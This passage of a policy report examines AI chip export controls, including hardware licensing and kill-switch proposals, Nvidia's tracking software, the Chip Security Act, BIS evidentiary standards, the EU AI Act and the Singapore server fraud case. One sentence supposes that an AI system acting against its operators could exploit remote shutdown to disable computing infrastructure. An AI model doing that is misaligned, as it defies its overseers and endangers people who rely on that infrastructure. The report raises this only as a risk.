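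Another option is a cap on operations. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a tamper-resistant module that would count a chip's calculations, stop a run about to exceed its limit, and perhaps disable the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. No such module is available yet, and they expect development to take several years. A developer might also evade a cap on individual chips by splitting the job into smaller ones.

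Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement highly speculative and say that nobody has proved its mechanisms feasible or robust. A remote shutdown feature could let criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, disable computing infrastructure, which might endanger people as well as cost money. They think remote enforcement may be justified only where the expected harm from AI is extremely high. Even then, they want traditional enforcement alongside it and methods to verify that the mechanisms still work as intended.

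Automation also relies on human judgement, but at an earlier point, when somebody sets the limit and approves the firmware (the low-level software built into the chip). A mistake at that point could affect every chip at once. An automatic rule can also respond only to what the chip measures. A chip can count its own operations, but it can't detect whether its user is secretly working for a listed company.

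Automatic enforcement therefore looks most promising for rules about quantities, when a violation would cause irreversible harm and an operator could quickly undo a mistaken stop. Most current rules on chip exports concern destinations and owners, so they are harder to enforce automatically.

### Location reports, licences and shutdown commands

Proposals for tracking and controlling AI chips often appear together in political debate, but they differ in what happens after a bad result.

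| Mechanism | How it works | What stops the chip | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip or server sends evidence of where it is | Nothing | A diverted chip keeps working until someone intervenes |
| Offline licensing | The chip counts operations against a fixed budget | The budget runs out and nobody renews it | Forged licences and altered firmware |
| Remote disabling | The chip responds to an authenticated command | An authority sends the command | Stolen commands, or a chip kept off the network |

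Location reporting provides only verification. If a chip licensed for Malaysia reports that it is in China, its owner can keep using it while officials decide what to do.

Offline licensing enforces a limit. In Al Ramiah and colleagues' version, a regulator or treaty body licenses each chip for a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows severely. The owner can then get a new licence over the internet or, if the chip has no connection, on a physical storage device. Sastry and colleagues outline a similar scheme in which the regulator periodically renews a digital certificate on the chip and the manufacturer administers it.

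Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a firmware version could be ready within a year and run on existing chips, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. They cite Intel On Demand as a precedent, a service that activates extra features in processors customers already have. The service shows that remote activation is practical, but not that it would withstand a state laboratory determined to defeat it.

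At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 10^21 operations in 30 days. A smuggler who took the chip just after its budget was renewed for that amount could use it for a month. A one-day budget would cut this to a day, but every honest operator would need the licensing service to work every day.

Remote disabling requires an authority to send a command. Under offline licensing, the chip stops if the authority does nothing, so customers must keep obtaining permission even when nobody has accused them of anything. This puts a heavier burden on customers, but it works better against smugglers, who could disconnect a chip to avoid a shutdown command.

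Under offline licensing, a chip stops automatically if its licence isn't renewed, but an official can still decide separately whether to renew it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the authority refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organisation. The official could take an informant's report into account when making that decision.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

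In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, it demanded documentation of the alleged backdoor, a hidden way into the chip.

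Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post soon after the summons, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was addressing Chinese customers and also American policymakers, some of whom wanted such controls. The post lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use Nvidia's chips, and a mistaken or malicious shutdown might affect systems like these.

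Reber's cautionary example was the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in access for the authorities. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*, Nvidia preferred user-controlled software features to permanent hardware controls.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in this position because it wanted to keep selling in China and avoid new obligations in the United States. But its security argument matches Sastry and colleagues' warning, and it applies most directly to remote disabling, since location reporting doesn't give an attacker a way to shut chips down.

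The dispute gives only limited support to the idea that customers will trust a checker that cannot punish them. China's regulator treated the possibility of remote shutdown as a security risk, so chips that verifiably could not be shut down remotely might be easier to accept. But the regulator also objected to location tracking. A customer that expects the information to reach a hostile government may reject even a system that only verifies.

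### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, is mainly about verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version would not require chipmakers to install location tracking or remote shutdown. It would accept some existing security practices and let the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules if they threatened US competitiveness.

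The Chip Security Act's central requirement is a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. It would have to allow, as far as practicable, reliable verification of whether someone had illegally diverted the chip. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

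The acceptable methods differ greatly in strength. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company and signals from the chip. A company's statement adds little if the company is lying. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could move evidence off-site before the inspectors came. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by requiring inspections at short notice.

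The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to pass on credible information about possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would thus leave checking largely to companies and their customers. BIS and prosecutors could use the results under existing export law, but chips in the wrong country would not shut down automatically.

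The industry has disputed whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is therefore weak evidence, though Nvidia's software soon made it more plausible.

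By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence legislation, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed that legislation, so the Act was still not law. Eastland says the Act would require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion. Either kind can detect diversion, but it prevents diversion only if someone acts on what it detects, or if smugglers expect that someone will.

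### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already had a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, which covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It would also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips were still there, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

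The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the collection as read-only, so the program can support a finding of diversion without giving Nvidia a way to switch off the chips. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the system uses signal delay to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, and customers can present the results during BIS checks.

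Nvidia can still put commercial pressure on anyone who refuses to enrol. It reportedly began requiring enrolment from Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

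TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed specific enforcement procedures or penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply. This weakens deterrence in practice, because a neocloud can see that it may lose business by refusing the software, but not what it would lose if the software located its chips in the wrong country.

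Checks can also burden honest customers before anyone imposes a penalty. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US export rules added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. He was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Verification appealed to him because it might make a restriction less severe, which is a different benefit from the trust supposedly gained by leaving sanctions to someone else.

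### Functions, staff and institutions

The arguments most strongly support treating verification and enforcement as separate functions. A regulator must make a decision beyond the verification check to use outside information, choose among responses, or require better evidence for harsher measures. One official could make all these decisions. The extra step adds delay and uncertainty, which deadlines and published penalties can reduce but not eliminate.

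The case for using separate staff is weaker. An analyst who has spent a week building a case that Tarnbrook trained a large model may be slow to notice a fault in the readings, so it could help to have an uninvolved colleague check them. This is a reasonable precaution rather than an established finding, and a small provider may not have enough people for it. A second team would also work for the same company, so it does little to correct the company's interest in keeping a customer.

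Separate institutions make most sense where the checker benefits from a particular result. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the companies it checks. It is a sensible choice for collecting location data because it knows the technology, but it would be a poor final judge of whether a large customer should be penalized. BIS can make that decision without taking over the software that collects the data, just as a regulator can order a suspension that a cloud provider carries out.

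That division still leaves BIS dependent on what Nvidia and its customers show it. The reporting duty in the Chip Security Act would make it riskier for Nvidia to ignore signs of diversion. If Nvidia stayed silent anyway, BIS would need another source to find out.

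## How can outside information lead to action without verification?

If a chipmaker ignores signs of diversion, BIS may still learn of it from a dismissed employee, a customs database or a tracking device hidden in a crate. An enforcer can often act on such information before a formal check. What it may do depends on the quality of the information, since a warning letter legally requires much less evidence than an arrest. Under some rules, the lack of verification is itself a reason to act.

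### Where outside information comes from

Informants can describe things that no instrument measures, such as who really controls a company or what its managers plan to do. Singapore's 2025 investigation of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips began with an anonymous tip, according to the country's law minister. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips. Rewards would probably attract more tips, including more bad ones, although lying to a federal agent is already a crime.

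Customs and payment records are most useful together. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, with exporting Nvidia chips to China without licences. According to the department, export records showed more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, but the payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from the forwarders. A shipment to a Malaysian forwarder and a payment from Hong Kong are each ordinary, so the suspicion came from the mismatch between them.

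Covert trackers give more direct evidence of where goods go. Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, some in the packaging and some inside the servers. Unlike a chip's built-in location checks, which the owner knows about, these trackers are hidden from the buyer and placed only in shipments that agents choose, so agents usually need some suspicion beforehand. Traders who handle diverted servers told Reuters that they search for the devices. A tracker they miss might expose a trick like the one in a US indictment that Anews describes, in which smugglers moved serial-number labels from real servers to dummies.

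In a teardown, a laboratory takes apart a finished product to find out what is inside and who made it. In October 2024 news organisations reported that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, had taken apart an AI processor made by the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a chip manufactured by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. A teardown can identify a chip's manufacturer, but not who ordered the chip or whether the manufacturer knew where the chip was going.

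Foreign governments and intelligence agencies also supply leads but rarely disclose them, and chip cases that openly rest on intercepted messages are hard to find. The nearest example is an allegation from June 2025, when an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had tried to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. The official made no evidence public, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between the two accounts.

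The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new effort, led by the Commerce Department, to work with intelligence officials on enforcing chip export controls around the world. The officials would look for countries where diversion was likely, and Commerce could then monitor chip use more closely there, especially where BIS had no resident export control officer. Most of this effort would use intelligence to decide where to check, which is less contentious than imposing a penalty based on it.

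### From a lead to a measure

Before acting on a lead, officials usually have to assess the information, look for corroboration and decide whether it meets a legal standard. They don't always do this in order, and an urgent case may leave little time for corroboration. Officials completed all of these steps for the Huawei teardown within about three months.

TechInsights' finding was the lead. Assessing it meant considering a plausible innocent explanation. TSMC had legally made processors for Huawei before September 2020, and Huawei could have stockpiled them. TSMC reportedly corroborated the lead by matching the chip to one it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

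No regime required TSMC's comparison or specified how to do it, so it was not verification in the sense used here. It may still have been better evidence than many formal checks, because TSMC knew its own designs and had little to gain from finding a match.

In November 2024, the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter that stopped shipments of certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. Commerce didn't need proof that Sophgo had lied or that TSMC had known about Huawei, and the letter also covered customers whom nobody had accused of anything. Commerce put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

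The same month, BIS issued a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out further checks for foundries, which make chips for other companies, and for the firms that package and test the chips. A foundry must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule removed two of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in China and some other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

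One suspicious chip led to action against a single customer, then against a group of customers, and finally to an obligation for a whole industry. Each step affected more companies but relied less on what TechInsights had found.

### How strong the evidence must be

US law has no single standard for acting against a suspected diverter. The table lists the standards roughly from weakest to strongest, though some measure different things and are hard to compare.

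| Standard | Who has to meet it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| "knowledge", which includes "reason to know" | the exporter | the exporter must get a licence or drop the sale |
| "unacceptable risk" of a prohibited use or diversion | BIS | a letter telling a firm that it needs a licence |
| "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" | a committee of several departments | the Entity List |
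| "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation has occurred or will occur | BIS or customs | an order to unload or return a shipment |
| necessary "to prevent an imminent violation" | BIS | a temporary denial order |
| "probable cause" | customs officers, police or a judge | seizure or arrest |
| more likely than not | BIS, before an administrative judge | a civil penalty |
| beyond reasonable doubt | the prosecution | a criminal conviction |

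Unlike the other standards, "reason to know" describes the exporter's state of mind, not the government's evidence. The export regulations treat it as a variant of "knowledge", which also covers "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true. The regulations allow an official to infer this awareness if an exporter wilfully avoids the facts.

The government can create this awareness by sharing what it has learned. In guidance from July 2024, BIS described "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a particular customer may be diverting goods. Such a letter does not itself impose a licence requirement, but the recipient can no longer claim it was not warned. If BIS tells a server company that an informant has linked Tarnbrook to a listed firm, the company has to look into the link before selling to Tarnbrook again, even though it never learns who the informant was.

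A stronger letter, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, imposes the requirement directly. TSMC received one. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule lets BIS send one when it considers that chips present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a prohibited data centre. BIS is predicting where the chips will go, so the recipient need not have done anything wrong. BIS can also restrict dealings with a named company by private notice, much as the Entity List does, without publishing an entry.

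To add a company to the Entity List, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has been involved, is involved or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). BIS adopted this criterion in 2008 and repeated it in *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025). A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decides by majority vote.

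"Specific and articulable" excludes a hunch, but it does not require an end-use check or any other set procedure. If the informant at Tarnbrook says only that the company "is helping the Chinese", that is probably too vague. If the informant names the listed firm, gives the account it uses and supplies three invoices, the committee has facts that it can state and test. The invoices are unverified and might be forged, but they could still be enough for a listing if the committee finds them credible.

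BIS can also use a listing when it is unsure who is behind a company. It can put an address with a high risk of diversion on the Entity List, and the licence requirement then applies to listed goods whenever a company using that address is party to the deal. Targeting the address makes sense because smugglers can register a new shell company faster than investigators can identify its owner. The restriction also applies to honest companies that rent offices there.

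A temporary denial order is faster and broader. It can bar a company from taking part in any transaction involving goods under the US export regulations, normally for up to 180 days at a time. BIS can issue one without first hearing from the company if it shows that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation can count as imminent if it is either close in time or very likely, so officials don't need to know the date of the next shipment.

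BIS used such orders against Aeroflot and other Russian airlines in April 2022, after flight-tracking data showed them flying US-controlled aircraft into Russia without the required permission. The data came from outside any inspection regime, but it was public and easy to check, because anyone could compare it with other records of the same flights.

Officials may be able to stop a single shipment without accusing the buyer. They can order a carrier to unload or return cargo if they have reasonable grounds to believe that exporting it violates the regulations. Seizing it generally requires probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe that somebody has broken the law or is trying to. An arrest requires probable cause to believe that a particular person committed a crime. A tracker's signal from Shenzhen may help justify seizing the rest of a consignment, but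 it doesn't identify who arranged the diversion.

Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant violated the law wilfully. They also need evidence that they can show in court, which an intelligence agency may refuse to release. BIS can instead seek a civil penalty, for which it has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. It usually doesn't have to prove intent.

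Placing a cloud company on the Entity List could cut it off from the chips its business depends on, yet the committee that decides listings can do this without a judge's approval and with less proof than BIS would need to fine the same company. The usual justification is that a listing prevents future harm and doesn't punish past conduct. That may explain the lower standard, but the company still can't buy chips, so its rights to challenge the decision matter.

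### The Unverified List

BIS keeps a separate list, the Unverified List, for foreign companies it has been unable to check. Federal regulations in the eCFR allow BIS to add a company if officials "cannot verify the bona fides" of that company, meaning its legitimacy and reliability as a user of controlled goods. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*, officials may have failed to find the company at its stated address, or the company may have been unable to show them the goods. BIS may also use the list when it has too little evidence to put a company on the Entity List.

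The restrictions are milder. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 32 Entities and Persons to Unverified List* (2023) explains that exporters selling to a listed company can no longer use licence exceptions, which allow certain sales without individual approval. Before other sales that need no licence, the exporter has to get a signed statement in which the company promises, among other things, to cooperate with end-use checks and provide its export records.

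If a check finds that chips are missing, that is fairly good evidence of diversion. Refusing to let inspectors in also counts against a company, and BIS treats obstructing a check as a possible ground for putting the company on the Entity List. But sometimes the company cooperates and its government blocks the visit. US officials need the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation to carry out checks in China, so a Chinese company can't arrange one on its own.

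In October 2022, BIS set deadlines for cases in which a government prevents a check. If the government has prevented the check for 60 days after the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process for the Entity List, which is stricter. A company could therefore face the Entity List about four months after the original request, even if no one has found that it misused anything. Adding the company to the Entity List still requires a decision. FinIntegrity writes that Washington "will" take this step, but Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Unverified List* reports only that BIS can.

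This pressures a government by restricting its companies, which is hard on those that wanted the inspection. Without the restrictions, though, a government could protect every diverter in its territory by refusing all visits.

The policy seems to have had some effect. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List after successful checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia was still preventing checks. Export Compliance Daily later quoted a BIS official as saying that the policy had continued to improve Chinese cooperation, but the official was judging the agency's own policy, and more checks don't necessarily mean better ones.

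FinIntegrity notes that the Unverified List is not meant to be punitive. It is still enforcement as defined here, because it restricts what a company can buy. The government imposes the restriction because it lacks knowledge, which may or may not be the company's fault.

### The November 2026 rule

The US interim final rule of 19 November 2026 applies similar reasoning to data centres, but leaves most of the work to chip sellers. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

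From 2022, the United States made it progressively harder for Chinese companies to buy advanced chips, but they could apparently still rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports then rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres could sell computing power to customers in China. An end-use check would miss this because the chips never leave the declared site.

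BIS had already warned the industry through guidance in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the guidance treated supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms as a red flag for possible military or weapons uses. BIS also warned that training such models could put a foreign company on the Entity List. The new rule depends on the amount of compute and requires no suspicion about weapons.

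A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips are destined for a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. As calculated earlier, the threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. National Law Review estimates that it would take five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, to exceed it.

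The threshold adds up compute across "linked" data centres, a term that covers sites that share resources and work as a single pool. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies how to add up compute as a key issue for public comments. One difficulty is whether to combine the compute of different customers. If four unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre, each is well below the threshold, but together they exceed it. The wording uses the plural "companies", which suggests combining their compute, while Katten advises operators to track the total for each customer group.

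Sellers also have to look beyond the data centre's direct customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the restriction can apply when, for example, a data centre rents compute to an Indonesian company that is training a model for a Chinese one. A seller in California is unlikely to discover that arrangement from its own records.

BIS therefore expects the seller to get details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether restricted parties own or control any of the customers directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, this is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", in the wording National Law Review quotes. Unless the seller resolves the red flag, it must get a licence or give up the sale.

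The presumption works even without evidence about the data centre's customers. An operator might refuse because it is hiding a Chinese developer, or because its contracts and local privacy law forbid disclosure. Suppose that 5 percent of data centres serve restricted customers above the threshold, and that 80 percent of these refuse to provide information, compared with 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 data centres, 135 would refuse, of which 40 would be serving such customers. A refusal would therefore raise the probability of a restricted customer from 5 percent to about 30 percent, but most of the data centres that refused would not have one.

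These figures are invented, and the true ones could be better or worse. They show that the presumption is best understood as a way to decide who must investigate, not as a claim about what refusals usually mean. The operator knows its customers far better than BIS or the seller does, which is a good reason to make it provide the answer. A small data centre might resolve the red flag without naming anyone by showing that its total capacity is below 12 million TPP and that it isn't linked to other sites.

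Because the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale, a seller that ignored a refusal might break the rule even if the data centre turned out to have no Chinese customers. The presumption would then penalise sellers for failing to verify. Sellers can avoid it if they are "able to resolve that red flag", but BIS has not yet shown how much evidence it will accept.

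BIS had already written a similar rule about ownership, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Exporters who couldn't determine who owned a foreign buyer had to resolve the question or apply for a licence (Tewarie, 2025, *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications*). BIS suspended the rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025), and PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* reports an extension to 10 January 2027.

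### Country licences and the transition

The November rule also requires a licence for most exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, whatever the seller knows about the buyer. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and the government can add others. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but most other law firms' summaries do not.

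This part of the rule is based on information about a whole country. A buyer in Singapore may have no record of violations and still need a licence, because other companies have used Singapore as a route to China. BIS will review each application individually and consider how well the destination enforces export controls and cooperates with US investigators. That gives the five governments a reason to share information, although a buyer has little influence over how well its government cooperates.

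Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from prior approval if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports identifying the parties, the destination and the number of chips. Katten describes another exemption, for systems that only recommend products or content, but warns that the rule's introduction and its legal text appear to conflict over how long that exemption lasts.

Data centres that already provide restricted companies with compute above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. After that, they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect did not need a new licence if they arrived within 30 days.

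A change of customers can create the same problem later. If a data centre begins serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs authorisation. A seller that ships without a licence must warn the buyer about this in writing. The operator then can't easily claim ignorance, but BIS still has to find out that the customers have changed, and records from the day of sale won't show that.

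BIS's authority to regulate rented compute is open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had them.

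BIS now claims that part of the restriction already existed, because a 2023 control on chips "for an entity" based in China has always covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It encourages companies that violated this control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call several such claims "contestable". If BIS is right, some companies violated the control while following what they reasonably took to be BIS's advice.

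### Special measures against cloud customers

All these export rules apply to chips or the companies that buy them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have let it act on the customers of American cloud providers. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report certain large AI training runs. Commerce could also have imposed "special measures", ordering providers to refuse or restrict accounts.

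A measure could have targeted one foreign person or everyone in a foreign jurisdiction. For a person, Commerce needed reasonable grounds to conclude that they had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of reselling them for that purpose. For a jurisdiction, it needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there were doing so. The evidence might have come from the provider's own records, but also from an intelligence agency or the victim of an attack.

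When deciding about a jurisdiction, Commerce would also have considered how easily US investigators could get information there. As with the Unverified List, a government's lack of cooperation could have counted against customers who had no control over it.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. The special measures came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021. The duty to report training runs came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI and lost its basis when Trump revoked that order. The 2021 order stayed in place, but no final rule appears to have followed, so the special measures remain a proposal. Even if Commerce adopted them, it could not use them to suspend Tarnbrook's account merely for training a large model without notice.

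### Alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets outside information start a case against the developer of a general-purpose model, but it usually requires further inquiry before the most serious measures. Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission that its model has met the conditions for systemic risk, such as passing the threshold of 10^25 operations. If the Commission learns of an unreported model another way, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. The article doesn't restrict how the Commission may learn of the model, so a press report or a tip from a cloud provider could lead to a designation.

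Article 90 also allows a panel of independent scientists to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The panel can do this when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It has to give its reasons and describe the relevant facts, and it can include information it gathered on its own initiative. Suspicion is a low standard, but the alert doesn't oblige the developer to do anything.

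The Commission can respond by demanding documents and information under Article 91. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the panel has warned of a risk across the EU, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code. A suspicion can therefore lead to a formal check, and the Commission can fine developers that refuse access or supply misleading information.

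Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for a risk to be reduced only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article doesn't set that condition for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is usually the harsher step. But EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so it would be risky for the Commission to skip the evaluation without a strong reason, such as an urgent danger.

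After an alert about a concrete risk, the Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk under Article 52 without evaluating it first. The Commission bases this decision on criteria such as the model's size, capabilities and number of users. The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It can ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months.

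## What happened when intelligence and inspections were put to the test?

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show how officials and companies acted on outside information, and how well inspections worked when someone tried to defeat them. Three involve AI servers that passed through Southeast Asia and may have ended up in China. In the fourth, Microsoft cut off some of a customer's cloud services after press reports about it. No trial had produced a verdict in any of these cases by late November 2026, so much of the evidence still comes from accusers.

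### Singapore, February 2025

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service acted on an anonymous tip and began investigating several companies that had bought AI servers. K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, told reporters on 3 March that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). According to *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (The Business Times), the case came to light after a US investigation into whether DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through third countries. The minister was better placed to know what prompted the police, but he also had an interest in presenting their work as independent of Washington.

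Investigators learned from documents that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. The investigators thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips but weren't certain, and they did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia. Shanmugam explained that "we have no visibility beyond our borders" and that Singapore had asked both Malaysia and the United States for information.

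By then the police had already carried out raids on 26 February. A journalist at the press conference said they had searched 22 locations and arrested nine people. The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon were managers at a group of companies called Aperia, and Li Ming controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life. Two weeks later prosecutors told a court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer asked for proof of that figure.

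Prosecutors could bring charges without knowing where the servers went because the alleged offence was lying rather than smuggling. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, as its Ministry of Home Affairs repeated in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), but it does punish people who obtain goods by false statements. Police allege that Aperia's managers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end-user of the servers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. To prove this was a lie, prosecutors need to show that Aperia never meant to be the end-user. Records from Malaysia would help, but so would evidence that Aperia resold the servers inside Singapore.

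Shanmugam had at first spoken of false declarations about the servers' final destination and warned that the charges might change as more information came in. The later wording depends less on facts that only foreign governments can supply.

Police charged a fourth person in the case, Aperia's finance chief Jenny Lim, on 2 April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026). In July, prosecutors added money-laundering charges and charged four companies. Police also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*.

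A fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, followed in November. Two companies where Shi held senior posts allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International for more than US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If prosecutors can prove those sales, that will be good evidence that Aperia was not the servers' end-user, although Aperia could reply that its plans changed after it bought them.

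Wei and the Aperia companies are contesting every charge, and none of the first four defendants had entered a plea by early July 2026. Shi and the two companies that bought the servers are due in court again on 4 January 2027. No court has yet decided whether anyone lied to the suppliers, and the authorities still say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

### Super Micro's dummy servers

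Singapore's investigators lost track of the servers in Malaysia. Auditors from Super Micro apparently thought they had found the servers they were looking for, but US prosecutors say the machines were dummies.

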